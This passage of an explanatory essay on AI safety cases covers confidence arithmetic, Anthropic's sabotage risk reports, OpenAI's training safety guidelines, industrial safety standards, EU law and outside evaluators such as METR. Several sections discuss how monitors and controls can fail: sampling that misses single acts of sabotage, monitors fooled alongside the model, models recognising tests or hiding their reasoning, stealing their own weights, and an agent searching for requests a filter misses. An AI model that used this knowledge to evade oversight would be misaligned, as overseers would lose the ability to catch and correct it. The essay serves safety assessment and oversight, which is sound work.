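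The researchers also looked for what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth for the purpose. The refund agent's case simplifies by treating the 1,000 tests as independent. If they are really 50 reworded situations, the limit could be as high as 5,800 wrong payments, and the yearly estimate would rise from $60,000 to $1,160,000. This is not close enough to the truth, so before they sign, the owners should ask how the shop wrote its tests.

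AI developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their general-purpose models, which is a practical obstacle for RobotCorp. A customer has to gather its own evidence about the model or assume the worst. The shop can assume the worst because its cap limits the loss, but RobotCorp has no equivalent cap, since a single bad line of code may be enough to injure someone.

### How much confidence a case deserves

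The RobotCorp study uses Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and examining safety cases. It requires an argument to be indefeasible, which means that the people making it have searched for defeaters (reasons it might be wrong) thoroughly enough that no credible new information would overturn the decision. The argument doesn't have to be certain, but it is unfinished if the answer to an ordinary question, such as "does anything else have the bank's key?", could still change the decision.

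In practice some doubts remain. Assurance 2.0 allows this only if whoever writes the safety case works out how much harm each doubt could lead to, and someone with the authority to do so accepts that risk. The old refund script could let a fraudster empty the shop's $200,000 account, and the shop can remove this doubt by changing the bank's key, so the owners would be foolish to accept that risk. They could reasonably accept the doubt about whether the model recognised its tests, because nobody can yet remove it completely and the daily cap still limits the loss if the doubt proves justified.

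Teams with many doubts have to choose which to investigate first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests weighing how much each doubt, or "defeater", would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be true and how much work it would take to resolve. By these criteria, the old script is the first doubt to investigate.

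They also consider whether confidence in a whole case can be expressed as a number. They distinguish this number from any probability inside the claim. For example, a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day can be 95% confident in the prediction if such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20. The 95% measures the reliability of the forecasts and isn't part of the prediction.

An author can usually be more confident in a weaker claim. The shop's 1,000 clean tests give about 63% confidence that wrong payments will stay within the manager's original limit of 100, but about 95% for the safety case's limit of 300.

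Confidence in the whole falls as the number of parts grows. Suppose a conclusion needs n supporting claims, and each has a probability d of being wrong. In the worst case the doubts simply add up, so

confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − n × d

If n claims are independent and each carries doubt d, the overall confidence is (1 − d)ⁿ, slightly higher than the 1 − nd given by the additive method. The cyber study applied both methods to a fragment of a safety case with only seven components. To reach 95% confidence overall, each component needed 99.3%. With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence would fall to between 65% and 70%. By the additive method, a case with 50 components would need 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

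For the shop, suppose an engineer puts the chance of error at 1% for each claim about the payment service. The daily maximum depends on three of these claims, so the owners can be at least 97% confident in it. The yearly estimate also depends on three, plus the test result at 95% confidence, so the owners can be at least 92% confident in it if real customers resemble the simulated ones. If they think there is a 20% chance that real customers don't, their overall confidence in the $60,000 estimate could be as low as 72%. A single figure for the whole case would not show this difference between the daily maximum and the yearly estimate.

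The probabilities for the individual claims are the hardest inputs to obtain. People estimate them subjectively, and outsiders often cannot see why an expert chose 99% over 95%. The cyber study therefore tried a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting experts' estimates, with language models as the experts. Others can rerun the procedure and read the reasoning. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, particularly if the models learned the same mistake from similar training data. Barrett and colleagues say the method is worth investigating but that credible figures are still very difficult to obtain.

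The study's example was an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk because it would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and posed no risk of new kinds of attack. The study left open whether any practical method could provide enough confidence for the most serious harms. It concerned the models of 2025, and the argument no longer works for the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking in 2026, so a case for releasing such a model has to rely on controls or trustworthiness.

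Developers could improve a safety case by supporting a claim with several different arguments, so that it holds if any one of them is sound. If the shop's bank imposed its own daily limit on refunds, the maximum loss would hold as long as either limit worked. Developers could also include the probability in the claim, as the shop does when it promises at most 300 wrong payments instead of none. Neither change supplies missing evidence, and developers mostly lack the evidence they need for catastrophic harms.

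### What Anthropic learned from its first attempt

Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was an early attempt to make this kind of case for a model in use. The report's lead author, Sam Bowman, says in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team initially planned to make three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend any, and that Anthropic would stop it if it tried.

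None of the three arguments was strong enough to stand alone, as the team had hoped. The argument from capability was weak because the model could already do considerable harm if it was not monitored. Bowman thought the argument about its intentions almost worked, but the team could not rule out rare failures. The argument from control was clear in principle, but no leading developer had all the necessary infrastructure. Despite these gaps, the three arguments could still have supported one another.

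The team instead described nine representative paths to catastrophe, such as a model stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or tampering with safety experiments. It defended a few dozen small claims about what Anthropic had found and which monitors would respond. It then wrote a couple of pages for each path on how the relevant claims together showed that the risk was low.

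Most of the work was finding out how the company operated. The team talked to hundreds of people to learn who would see a particular strange action by the model, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. It discovered that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, affected the argument for two or three of the nine paths. As with the shop's old script, much of the case depended on a small administrative fact that only someone tracing the argument would have noticed.

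The work took about six months. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the report followed in the autumn, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model. Bowman expected later reports to be faster because they could build on this one. He said Anthropic preferred the name "risk report" because in other industries "safety case" often implies rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics, and AI safety had not reached that standard.

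### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's own training was still paused after the breach of September 20. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training. They do not apply when OpenAI's staff or customers later use a model.

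The technical safeguards fall under alignment, containment and monitoring. To avoid rewarding bad behaviour, developers check training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them. They track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this would block further progress. Automated graders do not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its intentions.

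To test containment, OpenAI recommends using versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and every service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of the internet. Records of agents' actions go into storage that nobody can later alter. This protects the safety case's evidence, which the RobotCorp study identified as a weak point.

Monitoring has to catch most known kinds of misbehaviour, even if that means some false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run stops automatically. This rule helps only if somebody has tested the automatic stop, which failed in the September incident.

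The guidelines also assign responsibility for the safety case. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes a written dissent in which someone from another team looks for flaws in the case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team must respond to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI includes safety in performance reviews. If a new vulnerability might invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

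Three vetoes are safer than one if their holders notice different problems, but they add much less safety if all three holders hear the same briefing and want the same model finished. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. thezvi would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a control stops it. That seems right for a safety case, because a blocked attempt is evidence that the control works, but also evidence against any claim that the model would not try.

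OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability. An AI developer may not be able to rely on last year's evidence the way an aircraft maker relies on what it learned from similar aircraft. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. thezvi thinks the guidelines are far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

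### Paperwork and confirmation bias

Older industries have also produced bad safety cases. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work on the case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

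The shop could easily repeat this mistake. A manager who has already decided to launch the agent can fill in the table of claims in an afternoon, and it will look much like one based on a month of investigation. Language models make this even easier. The RobotCorp study warns that AI-written documents can appear coherent even when nobody involved understands the system, and that pressure to move quickly leaves less time for scrutiny.

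Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection. Because of confirmation bias, even honest, competent people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. She recommends in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. An engineer with that task would ask how to get $6,000 out of the payment service in a day, and would probably find the old script sooner than a colleague collecting reasons to trust the cap.

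Specialists in safety assurance also object to how AI researchers have adopted the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for a rethink of the foundations of AI safety cases. One difference is that its definition concerns whether a system is acceptably safe in a particular context, whereas Clymer and colleagues' concerns whether AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A refund agent that lost the shop a million dollars would still meet the second standard. Bowman also observes that people in AI safety use the term "safety case" loosely. The narrower standard is defensible for someone worried about the worst outcomes, but a reader who knows safety cases from aviation may think an AI safety case covers much more than it does.

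Assurance 2.0 partly answers Leveson by requiring a search for defeaters. The cyber study goes further and recommends challengers, some from outside the company, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in the developer's reasoning. OpenAI's written dissent serves the same purpose, as do the reviews of Anthropic's pilot report by an internal team and METR. The reviewers objected to some of the report's arguments, which suggests that they did more than approve it.

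But these reviewers usually start from the author's list of hazards and may miss what it leaves out. The shop can reduce this problem by asking a tester to write down ways of stealing from it before reading the case. Outside reviewers can also examine specific claims instead of giving a general opinion. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research will assess four claims about OpenAI's models, including that training did not encourage them to subvert their developers and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. If a reviewer finds one of these claims false, that is a definite defeater, and OpenAI can see which conclusions depend on the claim.

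Changing the question to how much risk exists also helps. Anthropic's team set out to estimate this, so finding a higher risk would not have been a failure. The company still had an interest in a low estimate, which is why the separate reviews were necessary.

Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they understand the safety case they are approving, so that it doesn't become mere paperwork. Each would write a personal statement, backed by tests of whether they can explain the argument, reason with it, challenge it, predict what the system will do and revise their view. They would also record what they do not understand and whether it matters. The researchers designed such tests for RobotCorp but have not yet tried them on anyone. The shop's owners could start by asking how much the agent could still lose in a day if the 1,000 tests turned out to be worthless. Before signing,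 an owner should be able to answer $5,000 and name the evidence behind that figure.

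## How standards, law and outside reviewers treat claims built on controls

The shop's owners may understand the safety case and still not know whether its evidence is good enough. Engineers who build machine tools, medical devices and chemical plants have faced the same question for decades, and the standards they have written answer much of it. Those standards accept claims based on limits and residual risk if certain conditions are met.

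### Design first, warnings last

ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, gives designers three ways to reduce a risk, in a fixed order. They should first try to design the hazard out, for instance by choosing a motor too weak to crush a hand. If that isn't possible, they should guard against it, perhaps with a fence that stops the machine when someone opens the gate. They should warn users only about the risk that remains, and a warning is no substitute for a better design or a guard. The order reflects how each measure can fail, since a guard can break or be removed and many people don't read warnings, while a
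 motor that is too weak to crush a hand remains so.

At the shop, a payment tool with no field for a card number designs out one hazard, because the agent cannot send a refund to a different card. The $5,000 cap is a guard. A notice telling customers that AI makes mistakes is a warning. An instruction in the prompt is also closer to a warning than a guard, because it works only if the model follows it. A reviewer who applied ISO 12100 to a sandbox would first ask why the agent needs to run code. The reviewer might ask of the approval gate why large refunds go through the agent instead of straight to a clerk.

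ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, deals more directly with residual risk. A manufacturer has to decide what risk is acceptable before it sees the results. It then has to verify that each control is in place and, separately, that the control works. The shop could show that refunds above $200 wait for a clerk by reading the code. To show that clerks reject wrong refunds, it would have to plant some and count how many they catch.

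The manufacturer must also check whether a control creates new hazards, as the shop's cap does when it delays refunds to honest customers. Finally, it judges the overall residual risk, because risks that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together. If the total is too high, the manufacturer can weigh it against the device's medical benefits. The manufacturer must tell users about any significant risk that remains. ISO's guidance on the standard distinguishes this disclosure, which only informs people, from safety instructions, which can reduce risk by helping them avoid harm.

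### Matching the evidence to the claim

IEC 61508 covers electronic and software systems that keep equipment safe, such as a controller that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. The engineer works out how much this safety function has to reduce the risk, and the answer determines its safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that are needed at most once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean trials needed if testing were the only evidence |
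|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column isn't part of the standard. It applies the 3/n rule to the highest failure rate that each level allows.

Engineers calculate how often hardware will fail from the failure rates of its parts. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead prescribes methods for specifying, writing and testing it. At higher levels, the methods are stricter and the assessors must be more independent. For SIL 4, they must come from a separate organisation.

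Suppose the shop's owners expect a fraudster to take control of the agent about once a year, and would accept losing the whole $200,000 account once in 500 years. The cap must then fail in no more than 1 in 500 takeovers, which puts it in SIL 2. The engineer's proof and tests could plausibly support that figure. The shop would also need records of how it specified the payment service and controls changes to it.

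A high level would be harder to reach with an approval gate. In the process industries, engineers usually credit a person responding to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A company that claimed a thousandfold reduction because a clerk looks at each request would need unusually good evidence that its clerks are reliable.

### A component that looks for the gaps

These failure rates assume that the need for a safety function is unrelated to the function's weak points. That assumption holds for a steam valve, but it may not hold for an agent, which may search for a request that its filter misses.

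Suppose a filter misses 1 harmful request in 2,000, which would put it in SIL 3 if such requests were rare and arrived at random. An agent that keeps trying different requests has an even chance of getting one through after about 1,400 attempts, which takes less than 25 minutes at one attempt a second. If the agent can then repeat the successful request, the filter fails almost every time and no longer qualifies for any SIL.

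Machine operators sometimes tape down a safety switch because it slows their work, so designers are supposed to consider what would tempt them to do it. But the machine doesn't help operators defeat the switch. IEC 61508 calls for a security analysis when malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and engineers can then use IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems. Its security levels depend on the type of attacker, from someone who breaks a rule by accident to a skilled group with extensive resources.

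Those levels suit an agent's sandbox better than a failure rate does. A developer would claim that the sandbox holds against an attacker of a stated ability, and a red-team result can support that kind of claim. The developer would still have to decide which level matches its model, and a new model might need a different one.

The comparison with machinery works best when the agent has little to attack. An engineer could assess the shop's cap much as they would a pressure valve. A record of running without failures is much weaker evidence that a sandbox will contain an agent that writes its own programs.

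### An official who accepts the risk

US federal agencies have a formal procedure for deciding whether a computer system may operate. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in Special Publication 800-37. An agency classifies the system by how much harm its failure could cause, chooses controls, puts them in place and has assessors examine them. A senior official then decides whether to accept the risk that remains.

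The authorising official receives a description of the system and its controls, the assessors' findings, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can approve the system for a limited period, attach conditions or refuse. Staff can prepare the decision, but only the official can make it. After approval, the agency keeps monitoring the system, and a significant change can require a new decision.

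The shop's residual-risk statement already contains most of this, including a named owner and a list of events that void it. The main thing missing is a plan for each weakness. For example, the statement includes the risk that an old refund script may still reach the bank, but not who will disable the script or by when.

The procedure relies on the agency knowing when its system changes, which is difficult if it rents a model that the supplier can update without notice. The official may also feel pressure to approve a system that colleagues already depend on. The official's signature shows who took responsibility, but the assessors still have to provide the evidence that the controls work.

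### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage its risks throughout its life. The risk that remains from each hazard after controls, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. ISO 12100 uses almost the same order. The provider also has to test the system against measures and thresholds it set in advance.

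The EU AI Act doesn't give a number for acceptable risk, so the provider largely decides what is acceptable. Article 14 bears on approval gates because it requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and override it, and that they stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. A clerk who sees only the agent's own summary would struggle to do this.

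The Act, as passed in 2024, applied Article 9 from August 2, 2026. The postponement that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary refunds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the shop let its agent decide which customers could buy on credit, Article 9 would probably apply.

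Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can show they meet by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, leave a safety margin for errors in their evidence, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

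The code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat that might copy itself out of the company or sabotage its work, and it lists sandboxes among the protections. This goes further than the machinery standards, which don't cover deliberate attempts by the equipment to escape.

California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). It is still unclear what would count as a violation. The fines encourage developers to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to little in them.

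### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before they deploy it, and to name the people accountable for it. It also advises them to decide when a person must approve an action, and to check that those approvals remain meaningful as staff get used to the agent.

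*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a more detailed method from GovTech, the government's technology agency. The method, called the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, starts from what an agent can do. An organisation lists the agent's abilities, such as running code or making payments, along with its components and design, and looks up the risks of each in a register. It rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and applies controls to those that reach its thresholds.

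Controls come in three levels: basic ones that organisations must adopt, standard ones that they should adopt or adapt, and best practices for high-risk systems. In one worked example, a research agent has 38 possible risks, of which 10 reach the thresholds and call for 17 controls. An agent that builds web applications has 48 possible risks, of which 25 reach the thresholds. The second agent can do more, but its imaginary owner also set a lower threshold for likelihood, so the 10 and the 25 aren't directly comparable.

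A risk has to reach both thresholds to be assessed, so an organisation can leave out a disaster because it is unlikely. Suppose the shop rates the emptying of its bank account at 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood. If it sets both thresholds at 3, the assessment omits that risk. Yet in the earlier example, the cap had only a 5% chance of being flawed, and that chance accounted for about two thirds of the expected loss from an attack. The mandatory controls might still cover the omitted risk, but the shop would be safer if it also reviewed every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely.

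Khoo and colleagues expect significant residual risk even after an organisation applies several controls. Two common sources are weaknesses in the controls themselves, as when a filter trained on old attacks misses a new one, and abilities that are dangerous only in combination. For example, the refund agent could leak customers' addresses because it can both read them and write to strangers. Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to reduce any residual risk they find unacceptable, but don't explain how to measure it. They also leave it to future work to test whether the listed risks and controls are the right ones.

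### METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6

Standards and laws mostly leave the first judgement about acceptable risk to the company that wants to use the system. An outside reviewer can check that judgement. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions.

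METR judged the conclusion and the reasoning separately, and had more doubts about the reasoning. It agreed with three of the four general claims behind Anthropic's case, but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the tests had missed. For three of the eight paths to catastrophe, METR only "mostly" agreed that the risk was low, because the argument relied too much on those tests.

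The evidence about the model's abilities was also thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom ultimately believed that the model could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Three had first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after follow-up questions, which METR worried might have pressured them.

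METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all activity in Claude Code, its programming agent, instead of 10%. Checking a tenth of activity is enough to find a common problem. If a model misbehaves 22 times and each incident has a 10% chance of being sampled, there is about a 90% chance that the sample includes at least one. But a single act of sabotage has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, however good the monitor is. METR noted that a message that triggers misbehaviour in one copy of a model might have the same effect on a copy serving as the monitor, so both would fail together.

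METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This record is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious misbehaviour and against dramatic abilities that testers had overlooked, but weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information who sees four weeks without a failure should put the chance of another 52 weeks without one at only about 7%. Public use also reveals little about sabotage inside an AI company, which several of the eight paths involved. A safety claim that depends on a record of public use can't support the decision to release the model, because the record doesn't exist until after the release.

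METR's draft review led Anthropic to improve its report, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor objections. Some of METR's remaining confidence rests on private information that readers can't check. Anthropic could also veto publication of the whole review, though this power led only to the rewording of one minor point. METR could say throughout that it was conducting a review, so outsiders might have noticed if the review had never been published.

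### Reviewers inside the companies

A reviewer who sees only a finished report can't easily discover a route around the controls that its authors missed. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore started to let some evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, both promised these evaluators editorial independence. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve full reports.

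The terms that followed vary a great deal between evaluators:

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Main limit on access | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Narrow scope | Anthropic has to approve publication |
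| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, with pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models | No public results on models that only OpenAI uses |

METR has the widest access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, from the French technology site Clubic, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with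 colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a regulator sends bank examiners.

OpenAI announced its first four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. Two of them, Transluce and Goodfire, are research labs that study how AI models behave and what happens inside them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

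Critics point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

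These restrictions matter most when an evaluator is looking for gaps in controls. Anthropic's own team found the file-permissions problem described in its pilot report by talking to hundreds of people. An evaluator who can talk freely only to approved staff is much less likely to meet the person who knows about the old refund script. OpenAI must also formally confirm what employees tell Apollo before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

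According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They may have a grievance, but they worked closely with outside evaluators and know what an employee can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator and often approves individual members of the evaluator's team. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but other sources confirm many of the restrictions the article describes.

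Outside evaluators need enough time and staff, as well as access, to do a thorough review. Mother Jones reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

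Even a limited outside review can produce useful evidence if the evaluator states the limits. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by disclosing that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Such a report is good evidence of the problems it describes, but weaker evidence that there are no others.

### Scoring the companies' promises

Outsiders without any access can still examine what companies publish. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

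They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best practice from all 12 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Controls and other ways of treating risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The large gap in governance suggests that most companies could improve quickly by copying their competitors. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, for example, and only Anthropic documented anything like a chief risk officer. Analysing risk seems harder, since even combining the companies' best practices would score only 28%.

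Two weaknesses bear directly on residual risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that hasn't defined acceptable risk can't show that its controls are good enough, however well they work. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

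The scores measure written commitments, so a company might do better or worse in practice. They also reflect some subjective judgement, and SaferAI based the criteria on a risk management framework that one of the study's researchers helped write. The study dates from 2025, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy. The percentages are therefore less informative than the individual gaps, which anyone can check against the latest documents.

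### Who verified the controls

A business can learn little about the products it can buy from either the frameworks or the evaluators inside AI companies. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) tried to fill this gap with AIRQ, a survey of 100 agents. They scored each agent on how easily an attacker could compromise it, how much damage would follow and how strong its defences were. They treat a large attack surface as a sign of broad capability. Only 11% of the agents combined a large attack surface with strong defences, while 40% combined one with weak defences.

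The security company Adversa AI led and published the survey that Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributes to "independent researchers". The project's *Authors & Contributors* page lists all three authors as members of the company. Adversa AI's press release, *AIRQ* (2026), also describes the survey as independent, on a website that invites visitors to book a product demonstration. Adversa AI may well have no ties to the companies it rated, but it sells security and so benefits when agents look insecure. It did publish its scoring rules, so others can check how it reached its results.

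AIRQ scores agents in their default settings, using documents and published research. Some of its findings follow partly from its definitions. For example, whether an agent can run tools explains 76% of the variation in potential damage. But AIRQ calculates potential damage from factors such as whether the agent can run code and reach files, so a strong relationship between the two is unsurprising.

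The overall score would mislead anyone who used it as a measure of safety. Adversa AI calculates it as

B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

where A is the attack surface, B the potential damage and D the strength of the defences. A higher score is supposed to be better, yet the score rises with B. The refund agent can't run code or change files, so its B would be about 1.25 on a scale of 1 to 10. It reads messages from strangers, has private data and can write to people outside the shop, which gives it an A of at least 4.8. With an A of 4.8 and the highest possible D of 15, it would score just under 2, in the band labelled "critical risk". Adversa AI designed the score to reward powerful agents with matching defences, so it penalises the shop for keeping its agent weak. A buyer who cares about safety should look at the three parts separately.

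The most widely quoted result is that 83% of claimed defences lack independent verification. The figure is a share of the points AIRQ awarded for defences, so it doesn't show how many agents are undefended or how many defences fail. Eugene Neelou, who leads the project, told Help Net Security that independent verification means evidence from public sources, which can include published research, code that anyone can inspect and documented compliance. A supplier that paid for thorough private testing of its sandbox could still be part of the 83%. A shop choosing an agent would have to ask for the test results to distinguish that supplier from one that has never tested its sandbox.
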